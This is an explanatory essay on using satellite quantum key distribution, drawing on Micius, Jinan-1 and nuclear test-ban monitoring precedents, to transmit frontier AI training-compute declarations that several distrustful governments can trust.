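# Satellite key distribution as a model for reporting the training compute of frontier AI

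## Training-compute reports and the case for an independent channel

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Governments now set thresholds for this total. A model above the threshold counts as frontier AI, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems, and its developer takes on extra duties. In a compute declaration, the developer tells a regulator how much compute it used in a training run and provides the details needed to check the figure.

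A developer normally declares its training compute directly to the regulator. This works while only those two care about the number, but it works less well once a foreign government also wants the number and has reason to doubt them both. Physicists have addressed a similar problem with satellites such as China's Micius, which can give ground stations in two countries the same secret key, provided the operators of both stations trust the satellite. Nobody seems to have published a proposal for using such keys to send compute declarations. The law, the cryptography and the satellite experiments each have their own literature, but the connection drawn between them here is an inference.

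### What the number measures

A developer can estimate the figure before switching on a single chip. For an ordinary language model the rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the word fragments in its training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

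That total falls between the legal thresholds of 10^25 operations in Europe and 10^26 in the United States. A chip that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second would take nearly 8,000 years to reach the US threshold, and 30,000 such chips would take a little over three months.

Compute appeals to regulators largely because of this physical bulk. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on how outsiders might check developers' claims, gives five reasons for working through compute. Frontier models need it, in amounts that have doubled about every six months for a decade, a roughly millionfold increase. Large clusters of chips are easier to detect than data or algorithms. Chips are physical objects, so a government can restrict access to them. The operations they perform can be counted. Finally, only a few companies can train at this scale, and a single manufacturer,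 TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

Compute also has the advantage that developers can know it earlier than a model's capabilities, which they cannot test until the model exists. Recital 112 of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, notes that developers allocate compute up front and so can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

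Compute is still only a proxy for danger, and it becomes less reliable as better algorithms let developers get the same ability out of fewer operations.

### Who has to report it

The EU's AI Act imposes the clearest duty to report training compute. Under Article 51, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and must include information showing that the model meets the condition, which in practice means a compute figure. Annex XI also requires the provider to include the training compute in the technical documentation it must keep and hand over on request.

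Article 52 prescribes no particular technical channel for the notification, which relies on the provider's own calculation of its training compute. The Commission can check the information later if it chooses, by demanding documents or evaluating the model itself, and can fine a provider that supplies incorrect information. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

The United States had a federal reporting rule for a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. They had to describe their training activities, their protection of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the results of safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's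 location and total computing power, which measures capacity rather than the compute used in any one training run. The order did not specify how to check a reported training total. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

California and New York then adopted the compute threshold without the reporting requirement. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send incident reports and summaries of certain risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same threshold and imposes similar duties. Neither law requires developers to state their compute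 totals, so neither needs a way to send or check them. Developers calculate the totals privately and decide whether they exceed the threshold. State officials must infer the result from the developers' conduct and never see the calculation. Illinois has since passed its own law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common themes across the three states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise describes an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks.

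Three frontier AI bills were pending in Congress in early December 2026. The most detailed on compute is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting the original training run together with any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. Developers would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce, according to a summary of the bill by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Registration would show only that a developer had crossed the compute threshold. The definitions, rulemaking powers and framework requirements in the July text do not require developers to report their total compute.

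The same text would require the Under Secretary to create a secure method for submitting assessment reports and "other sensitive information", and a process for protecting trade secrets. Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year, and neither side could hold a financial interest in the other. The audit would test whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, not whether it had counted its operations correctly. Compute alone would not determine who gets audited, because a firm would also need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

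The July text lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This looks like a mistake, because the threshold would need to be lowered if better algorithms brought dangerous abilities within reach of smaller runs. The Commission, by contrast, can amend its threshold, and Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters and the size of the data set among other grounds for designating a model.

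Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with its two rivals and describes no duty to report total compute in any of the three. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the verification. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), its sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency, but again no compute figure.

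The SAFE AI Act may still need a channel for reporting training compute. As Hashim and colleagues report, it would let the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, require companies to keep within bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious such input, and the government could not enforce a limit on it without knowing how much each company used. The bill's supporters have not yet had to explain how the government would get that figure or who would check it.

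Meanwhile, the Trump administration reviews models under an unpublished framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists two of the unknowns as which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second is directly relevant to any scheme that requires sending reports across a border.

### Three parties who do not trust one another

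Suppose a developer has finished a large training run, and its national regulator wants to know how much compute the run used. A second government has agreed to hold its own developers to the same limit on training compute, but only if it can be confident that the first country is keeping to it.

A compute total reveals little of what a developer wants to keep secret, but the details needed to check it reveal more. Anyone who knows that a run took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and that the model has 500 billion parameters can use the rule of thumb to calculate that the training data came to about 10 trillion tokens. From the size of the cluster and the length of the run, a competitor could learn something about how efficiently the developer works. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) attributes companies' reticence to the fear of losing the insights behind their competitive advantage. States also fear that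 rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems.

The regulator cannot rely on the developer's report alone, because a developer near the threshold has a reason to report a figure below it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight and verification.

The foreign government has more reason for doubt than the regulator. It doubts the developer for the same reasons the regulator does, and it also doubts the regulator, which may want its own country to stay ahead and could understate the figure, delay it or withhold it. Inspection would help, but the scientists on the UN board warn that even basic facts about location or computing capacity reveal strategically sensitive information. Governments can also open a direct line, as the United States has announced with China for AI incidents, but each government would still choose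 what to send.

In one scheme the board describes, developers would notify their host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would verify the notification before granting access. Involving the supplier is a real improvement on relying on the developer's declaration alone, but it helps less where the developer owns its data centres or where the supplier answers to the same government as the developer. A foreign government would worry most about those cases.

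An independent channel would address only what happens to a report between the developer and its readers. If a route that neither government controls delivers the same report to both, the home regulator cannot edit the foreign copy. In a purely domestic scheme, where the regulator is the only reader, it is hard to see what such a route would add to an ordinary encrypted upload. The board notes that it can be hard to find a third party that everyone trusts to perform an audit, and the same difficulty applies to finding one to run the channel.

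### Keys, pads, tags and signatures

A cryptographic key is a string of bits that controls how a message gets scrambled or checked. The simplest way to use one is to XOR it with the message, which compares them bit by bit and gives 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. XORing the result with the same key restores the original message.

A one-time pad encrypts a message by XORing it with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. For example, a developer could report its training compute as a four-bit number, in units of 10^25 FLOP. If it had used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, its message would be eleven, or 1011 in binary.

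| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Report (eleven units) | 1011 |
| Shared random key | 0110 |
| Sent message: report XOR key | 1101 |
| Recovered report: sent message XOR key | 1011 |

An eavesdropper who sees 1101 learns nothing about the figure. The report is eleven if the key is 0110 and one if the key is 1100, and every other possible report also matches exactly one key. Since all sixteen keys are equally likely, no amount of computing power helps the eavesdropper. The protection is lost if the developer reuses the key, because XORing the two sent messages cancels the key and leaves the XOR of the two reports.

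The pad does not prevent tampering, however. Suppose someone on the route flips the first bit of the sent message, turning 1101 into 0101. The regulator applies the key and gets 0011, which is three. A run above the American threshold now appears to be well below it, and the person who changed the message did so without knowing the key or reading the report.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, commonly 256 bits, that anyone can compute without a key. Changing one digit of the file changes the hash unpredictably, and finding two files with the same hash is infeasible in practice. A reader can use a hash to detect an altered report, but only if they already have the original hash from somewhere the tamperer could not reach, because whoever alters the report can also compute a new hash for it. Hashes are also commonly used in what Harack calls cryptographic commitments, which identify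 data without revealing it. These let a developer commit to its records now and show later that it has produced the same ones. Because a compute total is easy to guess, the developer has to mix in a secret random value before hashing it. Otherwise a rival could hash every plausible figure and look for the match.

An authentication tag is a short check value that the developer computes from the report and a secret key it shares with the regulator. The regulator repeats the calculation, and if anyone has changed even one bit of the report in transit, the two tags will almost certainly differ. This is enough for two parties who trust each other, but not when a third party also needs to verify the report, because anyone who can check a tag can also make one. The regulator could write its own version of the report and give it a valid tag, and a foreign government with a copy of the key could not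 tell whether the developer or the regulator had written it.

A digital signature removes that ambiguity. The developer signs the report with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The regulator can then pass the report to a foreign government but cannot change it undetected, provided that the foreign government is sure the public key belongs to the developer. This is a strong argument against building anything more elaborate, because a signature protects a report's contents no matter who carries it. However, a signature cannot ensure that the carrier delivers the report.

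### Secret, unaltered, complete, true

A compute report raises four separate questions, and answering one well does not help answer the others, so it is not enough to call a reporting system "secure."

Encryption keeps a report secret as long as only authorized parties have the key. A one-time pad hides the contents but not the fact that a developer sent something on a particular day, which may be informative if developers report only when a model crosses a threshold.

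Tags and signatures are used to check whether the report has been altered. Secrecy doesn't ensure this, since a message can be perfectly secret and still arrive wrong, as in the flipped-bit example. Nor is secrecy required. Anyone can read a signed report on a public website, and tampering with it can still be detected.

Completeness is harder to establish. If the developer numbers its reports, a reader who holds numbers 14 and 16 can see that 15 is missing, but numbering does not reveal a run that the developer never declared. A single figure can also be incomplete, because the laws differ on what to count. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the definition in the July FRONTIER text does not mention, so a developer could honestly report two totals for the same model. A usable declaration would have to state what the developer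 counted.

The foreign government cares about whether the reported figure is true, and the channel cannot show that. A developer that has used eleven units can write 0011 (three), encrypt it with a fresh pad, sign it and send it, and the false figure will pass every check. The signature does tie the false statement to the developer, which matters if there are fines for lying. Finding out that the figure was false takes evidence from outside the channel about the chips and what they did.

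## How a satellite gives two ground stations a shared key

Two parties must hold the same key before they can use a one-time pad. A courier could carry the key on a drive. Quantum key distribution (QKD) instead creates it at a distance, using pulses of light so faint that intercepting them causes measurable errors.

This works through optical fibre for a few hundred kilometres at most. The glass absorbs more of the light with every kilometre, and amplifiers don't help because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied exactly. Liao, Cai and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Satellite-to-ground quantum key distribution* that 1,200 km of fibre would deliver one usable bit in six million years, even with a perfect light source and noiseless detectors. Light from a satellite crosses only about 10 km of thick air and travels the rest of the way through near-vacuum. Micius, which China launched in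 August 2016 to an altitude of about 500 km, produced roughly a thousand bits of key per second over distances of up to 1,200 km.

### One pass over Xinglong

Micius comes over the Xinglong station, near Beijing, once a night at about 12:50 a.m. The window in which it is usable, called a pass, lasts around five minutes. Sunlight would overwhelm the signal, so the experiments ran only in the dark. *Micius quantum experiments in space* (Lu, Cao and colleagues, 2022) reports that the planners also wanted a forecast of clear skies and a satellite that would climb more than 30 degrees above the horizon.

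Micius turns towards the station ten minutes before it enters the Earth's shadow. The satellite and the station then aim beacon lasers at each other to keep their telescopes aligned, which is hard because Micius moves at 7.6 km per second. After 1,200 km, the satellite's beam is about 10 metres wide, and the receiving telescope has an aperture of 1 metre.

The key comes from a procedure called BB84, named after Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard, who proposed it in 1984. It stores each bit in the polarisation of a light pulse, meaning the direction in which the light wave vibrates. BB84 uses four directions, in two pairs. In the upright pair, horizontal stands for 0 and vertical for 1. In the diagonal pair, −45° stands for 0 and +45° for 1. A detector set for one pair reliably distinguishes the two directions in that pair, but gives a random result for a pulse from the other pair.

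For every pulse, a noise source on the satellite picks the bit and the pair at random. The station's optics also choose a setting at random. Here are six pulses that happen to arrive:

| Pulse | Bit | Polarisation sent | Station's setting | Station's reading | Kept for the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | vertical | upright | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −45° | upright | 1 (by chance) | no |
| 3 | 0 | horizontal | upright | 0 | 0 |
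| 4 | 1 | +45° | diagonal | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | vertical | diagonal | 0 (by chance) | no |
| 6 | 0 | −45° | diagonal | 0 | 0 |

Afterwards the station announces by ordinary radio which pulses it detected and which setting it used for each, but not the values it read. The satellite replies with a list of the pulses where the settings matched. Both sides throw away the rest, a step called sifting, and in this example they are left with 1010. Anyone listening to the radio learns which pulses were kept but not their values.

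Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts every pulse, measures it and sends on a replacement. She has to guess the setting, because the satellite reveals it only later. Half her guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess gives the station a pulse from the wrong pair, which it misreads half the time. A quarter of the station's sifted bits therefore differ from the satellite's.

Micius typically saw error rates of 1 to 3%, which stray light and imperfect optics can explain. But an eavesdropper who intercepted one pulse in 25 would add one percentage point to the error rate, and nobody could tell her errors from the ordinary ones. The operators therefore assume that eavesdropping caused every error and shorten the key accordingly.

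### Why some of the pulses are decoys

The argument so far assumes that each pulse contains exactly one photon, the smallest unit of light. Micius instead uses ordinary lasers, turned down until a pulse contains 0.8 photons on average. The number varies randomly from pulse to pulse: about 45% of pulses are empty, 36% contain one photon and 19% contain two or more.

An eavesdropper with good enough equipment can exploit those 19% of pulses by keeping one photon from each and letting the others continue. Once the station has announced its settings, she measures her stored photon the right way and gets the bit without causing any error. She can't split a single photon, so she blocks the pulses that contain only one. The operators might not notice, since they expect to lose nearly all the photons anyway. In measurements by Lu and colleagues, about one photon in 800 got through when the satellite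 was 530 km away, and about one in 25,000 at 1,600 km.

Decoy pulses expose this attack. The satellite randomly mixes pulses of three brightness levels. Half are bright, averaging 0.8 photons, a quarter are dim, averaging 0.1, and a quarter are empty. The eavesdropper can count the photons in a pulse, but she can't tell from the count which level the satellite chose. Ordinary losses affect bright and dim pulses in the same proportion, so a bright pulse should remain about eight times as likely to register as a dim one. If she let through only pulses with two or more photons, the ratio would rise to about 40, because fewer than one in 200 dim pulses has that many. The empty pulses measure background noise, since anything the station detects during one must be stray light or a detector fault.

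After the pass, the satellite reveals which pulses belonged to which batch. The operators use the counts to calculate the smallest number of sifted bits that could have come from single photons. Only those bits can contribute secrecy to the final key.

### From sifted bits to a finished key

Liao and colleagues report figures for a pass on 19 December 2016. Micius sent about 27 billion pulses in 273 seconds. The station recorded 3,551,136 detections, and sifting left 1,671,072 bits. On average 1.1% of these were wrong, so the two copies of the key differed in about 18,000 places.

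In a one-time pad, each wrong key bit produces a wrong message bit, so the satellite and the station need identical keys. They find errors by comparing the parity of groups of bits, meaning whether each group contains an odd or even number of 1s. If the parities differ, the group contains an error, and further checks on overlapping groups locate it. These comparisons go over the open radio link, so each one gives an eavesdropper a little information about the key.

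Privacy amplification removes what she may have learned. Both sides compute a shorter key in which each new bit is the XOR of many randomly chosen old bits. Someone who knows two of three random bits still has no idea what all three XOR to. In the same way, partial knowledge of the old key becomes almost no knowledge of the new one, provided that the new key is short enough. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Microsatellite-based real-time quantum key distribution*, give the length as

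final key = s × (1 − H(e)) − leak

where s is the minimum number of bits from single photons, e is the highest plausible error rate among them and "leak" is the number of bits given away during error correction. H(e) measures how much an error rate of e could have told an eavesdropper:

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

It is 0 when there are no errors and reaches 1 when half the bits are wrong, at which point no key is left.

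A short pass yields few detections, so the highest plausible error rate can be far above the observed one. *Statistical Fluctuation Analysis for QKD between Micius Satellite and Graz Ground Station*, by Liu, Scheidl and colleagues, analyses 120 seconds of data from June 2017. The observed error rates were between 1.3 and 2.0%, but with so few detections, the team had to allow for a rate of almost 10% among the single photons. At that rate, the formula discards about 46% of the single-photon bits, compared with 14% at an error rate of 2%.

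The December pass produced a final key of 300,939 bits, less than a fifth of the sifted bits. Liao and colleagues accepted a one-in-a-billion chance that their statistical estimates were wrong. Their calculation left out any information that might leak through small differences between the satellite's eight lasers, and researchers later found flaws of that kind in Micius.

### The radio link has to be authentic

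BB84 is secure against an eavesdropper who only listens to the radio conversation, but it gives no protection against one who can alter it. She could pose as the station to the satellite and as the satellite to the station, run the whole procedure once with each, and finish with one key that matched the satellite's and another that matched the station's. Neither side would see an unusual number of errors.

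The satellite and the station therefore have to authenticate what they send. Jinan-1, a smaller Chinese satellite that followed Micius, uses signatures for this. As Li and colleagues describe it, the station signs the instructions for making the final key, the satellite checks the signature and signs its reply, and either side abandons the key if the check fails.

Tags and signatures both depend on keys that the two sides already trust, so QKD needs some trusted keys before it can produce a long supply of new ones. Somebody has to install these first credentials, probably before launch, and whoever does it decides which stations the satellite will recognise. If several governments that distrust each other are to share the scheme, that decision is political, and the physics of QKD can't remove the need for it.

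### The relay step

So far the satellite has shared a key only with one station, and Xinglong has no use for a key that it shares only with a satellite. A few hours or days later, Micius passes over Graz in Austria and makes a second, unrelated key there. Following the notation of Liao, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Satellite-relayed intercontinental quantum network*, call the Xinglong key MX and the Graz key MG. The satellite XORs the two and sends the result down by ordinary radio. In eight bits:

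| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| MX, held by the satellite and Xinglong | 10110010 |
| MG, held by the satellite and Graz | 01101100 |
| Broadcast: MX XOR MG | 11011110 |
| Xinglong computes: broadcast XOR MX | 01101100 |

The last line is MG, so Xinglong and Graz now have the same key. The broadcast is one key encrypted with the other as a one-time pad, so someone who picks up 11011110 learns nothing about MG.

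The broadcast uses up MX, and the stations' shared key is only as long as the shorter of their two keys. The broadcast also needs its own authentication, because a flipped bit would give Xinglong a wrong bit of MG.

The satellite could repeat the step with a third station by sending it MG encrypted with that station's key, though this is an extrapolation, as the experiments linked stations in pairs. In a compute-reporting scheme, the developer, its regulator and a foreign government could then all hold the same key, and the foreign government could decrypt the developer's report without going through the regulator. The developer would still have to sign its report to show who wrote it, since all three would hold the key.

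The satellite has both keys in readable form, which is a weakness. Liao and colleagues state that the two stations and the satellite all hold the shared key, and they list having to trust the satellite as a limitation. It is a trusted relay, so whoever controls it could read everything the stations encrypt with that key. Satellites that distribute entangled photons can avoid this, but so far they have produced far less key.

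The satellite can also carry the message. Li and colleagues describe how a station in the city of Jinan encrypted a message with its own key and sent it by laser to the satellite Jinan-1. On the next orbit, the satellite made a key with Nanshan, a station in the far west of China. It then sent Nanshan the encrypted message and the XOR of the two keys. Nanshan used the XOR and its own key to recover Jinan's key and decrypt the message. The whole trip took about an hour and a half.

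The published work describes nothing closer to a satellite delivering a report. Delivering the report would also give the satellite more power over it. A satellite that relays only keys could be used to spy on a report sent by another route, but not to withhold it, whereas one that carried the report could be used for both.

### China and Austria, 2017

From May to July 2017, Liao and colleagues made keys between the Micius satellite and each of three ground stations, Xinglong, Nanshan and Graz. Xinglong and Graz are 7,600 km apart. The passes were all at night and lasted about 300 seconds, with error rates of 1.0 to 2.4%.

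They report final keys of 400 to 833 kilobits, which are almost certainly totals per station. Their tables rule out yields per pass, because the passes listed yielded only about 60 to 400 kilobits each. Three passes over Xinglong gave 61, 141 and 198 kilobits, which add up to exactly 400. Two passes over Nanshan gave 305 and 398, and four over Graz produced about 800 in all. Lu and colleagues repeat the 400 to 833 range in their 2022 review without explaining it.

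The relay step gave Xinglong and Graz a shared key of 100 kilobytes, or 800 kilobits. The three Xinglong passes in the table would have covered only half of that, so the team must have used key from other nights too.

Scientists in Beijing then sent a picture of the philosopher Micius to Vienna and received one of the physicist Erwin Schrödinger in return. The files were 5.34 and 4.9 kilobytes, and encrypting both with one-time pads used about 10 kilobytes of key. Besides the satellite, the scientists had to trust six relays on the ground, which carried the key over 280 km of fibre between the Xinglong station and Beijing.

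The video call on 29 September 2017 got more attention. The Chinese and Austrian academies of sciences talked for 75 minutes and exchanged about 2 gigabytes of data. They used only about 70 kilobytes of key, far too little for a one-time pad. They encrypted the call with AES-128, a standard cipher that can encrypt a large amount of data with a 128-bit key, and changed the key every second. Over 4,500 seconds, that comes to 72 kilobytes of key.

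Nobody knows a practical way to break AES-128, but it has not been proven secure, as a one-time pad has. The satellite supplied fresh keys for an ordinary encrypted call. Graz was collecting about 200 kilobits of key per pass that summer. At that rate, a one-time pad for the same call would have taken about 80,000 passes, or more than two centuries even if every night were clear.

Compute declarations are much smaller than video calls. Even the worst listed pass, at 61 kilobits, would provide enough key to encrypt about 7.6 kilobytes, or two or three pages of plain text. A declaration with the compute total, the dates of the run, the type and number of chips, and a few hashes would fit easily. Key supply is therefore unlikely to rule the idea out unless regulators also want the raw logs.

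### Later upgrades and Jinan-1

Lu and colleagues report that about three years after the first experiments, Micius reached 47.8 kilobits of key per second, more than 40 times the earlier rate. The increase came from doubling the pulse rate, using a slightly larger ground telescope, losing less of the light it caught and choosing matching settings more often. *Application and Development of QKD-Based Quantum Secure Communication*, a 2023 review, says the upgraded satellite could relay at most about 36 megabits a week between stations. That is 4.5 megabytes, enough for several thousand short declarations.

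The ground stations were a bigger obstacle to wider use. The optical equipment at the original stations weighed about 13 tonnes. *Portable ground stations for space-to-ground quantum key distribution* (2022) describes versions under 100 kg that a crew could install on a city rooftop within 12 hours. The team tested them with Micius at six places in China and got about 50 kilobits of key per pass, a small amount that would still be enough for a short report.

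Jinan-1 was designed for small ground stations. It launched on 27 July 2022 with a quantum payload of 23 kg, compared with about 250 kg for Micius. One laser produces all its pulses, 625 million per second, which avoids the problem of eight lasers being distinguishable. Jinan-1 also exchanges data with the ground by laser, so it produces finished keys while it is still overhead. Micius had to do its sifting and error correction over a slow radio link, and finishing a key could take a long time.

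Li and colleagues list 18 passes over four sites in China between September 2022 and September 2023. Each pass yielded between 262,656 and 592,384 bits of key, and the lowest yield was more than four times the lowest in the 2017 tables. During one pass over Wuhan, the Moon drifted into the telescope's field of view. The error rate in one batch of bits rose to nearly 10%, but the pass still delivered 321,536 bits.

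The version of *Microsatellite-based real-time quantum key distribution* that *Nature* published in March 2025 reports a new record of 1.07 million bits of key in one pass, or about 134 kilobytes. It also adds an intercontinental link, in which Jinan-1 relayed a key between Beijing and Stellenbosch in South Africa, 12,900 km apart, according to the University of Science and Technology of China, which led the work (USTC (2025)). The two stations exchanged photographs encrypted with a one-time pad, as Beijing and Vienna had done.

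These results come from successful passes, and Li and colleagues ran their experiments in favourable weather, so the results don't show how often cloud makes a pass fail. A developer that has to report within two weeks, as the EU requires, could probably wait for a clear night, and it could also store key in advance. A regulator that wanted an answer the same day would need several satellites, several stations or a backup.

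### Missions in late 2026

The two satellites known to have relayed keys between continents are both Chinese. This is awkward because no interested party is supposed to run the channel, and China is one of the countries whose training compute other governments would most want to know about. Alternatives are being developed, but progress is slow.

Europe's main project is Eagle-1, a €130 million programme led by the satellite operator SES with support from the European Space Agency (ESA) and the European Commission. It was originally due to launch in late 2024. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Eagle-1 Slips to 2028* (2026), the managing director of SES Techcom told a conference in May that the payload still had technical problems and that the launch had moved to the end of 2027 or early 2028. That date is second-hand, and at the end of October ESA's mission page still gave late 2026 or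 early 2027. Work on the ground is progressing, and in July SES announced, in a release carried by WebWire, that it and Airbus had leased land at Noordwijk in the Netherlands for a station to receive Eagle-1's keys. Nexithon Technologies reports that SES expects the station to start receiving them in early 2028.

According to the same article, Britain's SPOQC satellite is already in orbit, and so is the payload for QKDSat, a commercial project that Lu and colleagues associate with the British company Arqit. A satellite in orbit can still be some way from delivering keys to two countries. Even with a large national programme behind it, Micius took ten months from launch to its first keys over Graz.

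In 2025 Whalen reported in *The Debrief* that the Micius team planned to launch four microsatellites with China Telecom in 2026, and that Canada would launch its Quantum Encryption and Science Satellite (QEYSSat) the same year. It is uncertain whether either plan has stayed on schedule. QEYSSat reverses the usual design by putting the light source on the ground and the detectors in space. A ground station would control the lasers that make its own key, but the satellite would still hold the finished key.

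## Requirements learned from nuclear treaty monitoring

A compute channel would have to carry data out of a site whose owner other governments suspect of cheating. The closest working precedent is nuclear arms control. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviets had proposed three on-site inspections a year, and the Americans were asking for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Inspections mattered because distant seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

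An instrument kept inside the monitored country could collect data all year. Gustavus Simmons, who led cryptography at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on how to make that data trustworthy to both sides. *How to Insure that Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance are Trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) presents the solution Sandia reached after nearly two decades.

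### A box that the host can read

The plan was to put American seismometers in Soviet boreholes. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes the sensors as being in a steel tube, in a hole filled with concrete. The sensors would probably have detected any attempt to dig them out. The weak point was getting the recordings out, since they had to pass through Soviet hands.

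The host is the country with the station, and the monitor is the country that reads the data. The monitor needs to know that the host has not replaced the recording of an explosion with one of a quiet day. No host would accept a foreign box that sent encrypted messages, because the host could not read them and the box could be reporting on anything. Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, believes this was the first application to need authentication without secrecy. The US military's usual method was unsuitable because it proved where a message came from by encrypting the whole message.

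In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The station would send its data unencrypted, followed by a short authentication tag made with a key that only the monitor knew. The host could read the data immediately, but the tag looked like random bits and might have concealed a message. The monitor therefore gave the host the key afterwards so that the host could recompute the tag. A match reassured the host, because to hide a chosen message in the tag the monitor would have had to find a key that turned that day's data into exactly those bits. Simmons points out that the monitor trusted the system for the same reason, since a host that wanted to forge data would also have had to work out a key from a message and its tag.

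The monitor could not hand over the key in advance, because a host that could check tags could also make them. Changing the key for each short block of data reduced the host's wait for the key to little more than a signal's round trip by satellite, but did not eliminate it, so the host could discover a hidden message only after letting it out.

Digital signatures, which became available a few years later, removed the wait. The station signs each message with a private key, which it erases if anyone tampers with the station, and the host gets the public key beforehand. The host can hold each message briefly, check that it contains only what the treaty allows, and then release it. The signed text includes the station number, date, time and message number, which makes it hard to pass off an old recording as new.

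Satellite keys would bring back the 1972 problem, since everyone who shares a key from Micius can forge tags with it.

### Convincing someone else

In the signed version, the United States would have installed the private key, so it could have forged a recording of an explosion. This matters little if the only response to a violation is for the United States to leave the treaty, since it knows whether it forged the evidence. But if it wants the United Nations to act, the host can dismiss the recording as a fabrication.

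Simmons proposed passing the data through a chain of signing devices. The host, the monitor and an arbiter each build one with its own private key, and everyone holds all the public keys. A forger would need every private key. The host could not disown a message by publishing its own private key, because the other signatures would still authenticate it. If everyone else conspired against the monitor, the monitor would still know which messages were real but could not prove it to outsiders. Simmons concludes that each participant needs to trust only the part it contributed.

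Anderson describes two further precautions. The sealed package could generate its own key after both sides had closed it, so nobody could later claim that a defecting official had taken a copy. One side could also build several devices and let the other choose some to take apart. If the other side dismantled nine out of ten, a single rigged device would have a one-in-ten chance of being installed.

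A developer that writes its own compute declaration can simply sign it. The chain is useful if the report comes from a device the regulator built, or if the developer might later say someone stole its key.

### Hidden messages in readable reports

Letting the host read every message was not enough to prevent hidden communication. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of this problem to 1978, when the United States was considering how to show the Soviet Union the number of Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. In Anderson's account, trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among the silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would sign a one-bit message indicating whether a missile was present, and an American facility would pass it on to Moscow. Simmons realised that the signature could also carry ten extra bits, which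 would be enough to identify the silo because they can distinguish 1,024 locations.

The mathematics is sound, but some of the history is doubtful. Klaus Schmeh's ScienceBlogs post *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) notes that Simmons wrote his account about twenty years later and may have confused the Minuteman with another missile, the MX. The United States never used the scheme, and the National Security Agency thought the leak would be easy to prevent in practice.

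Many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so the same report has many valid signatures. A device's choice among them can carry information. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) calls this a subliminal channel and shows how to build one in Taher El Gamal's signature scheme.

Here is a version with very small numbers. The report is 11, for eleven units of compute, and the device's private key is 6. Its public key is 5⁶ mod 23 = 8, where "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23. To sign, the device picks a number r, supposedly at random, and computes

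x = 5^r mod 23

It then finds the y for which

6x + ry = 11 (mod 22)

The signature is the pair (x, y). The host checks it by computing 8^x × x^y mod 23, which should equal 5¹¹ mod 23, or 22.

| r, the hidden number | Signature (x, y) | Result of the host's check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (10, 13) | 22 |
| 5 | (20, 9) | 22 |

Both signatures are valid, and the host sees the same report with either. But someone who knows the private key can put x and y back into the second equation and solve for r. For the first signature, 60 + 13r must leave a remainder of 11 when divided by 22, so r = 3. With numbers of realistic size, the host can't feasibly find r or the private key. The hidden message can be as long as the report.

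A device can still leak information through its signatures when the recipient doesn't have the private key. As Anderson explains, it can try one random number after another until an agreed part of the signature contains the bits to be sent. Ten bits take about a thousand tries. His remedy is a deterministic scheme such as RSA, in which the device has no random number to choose.

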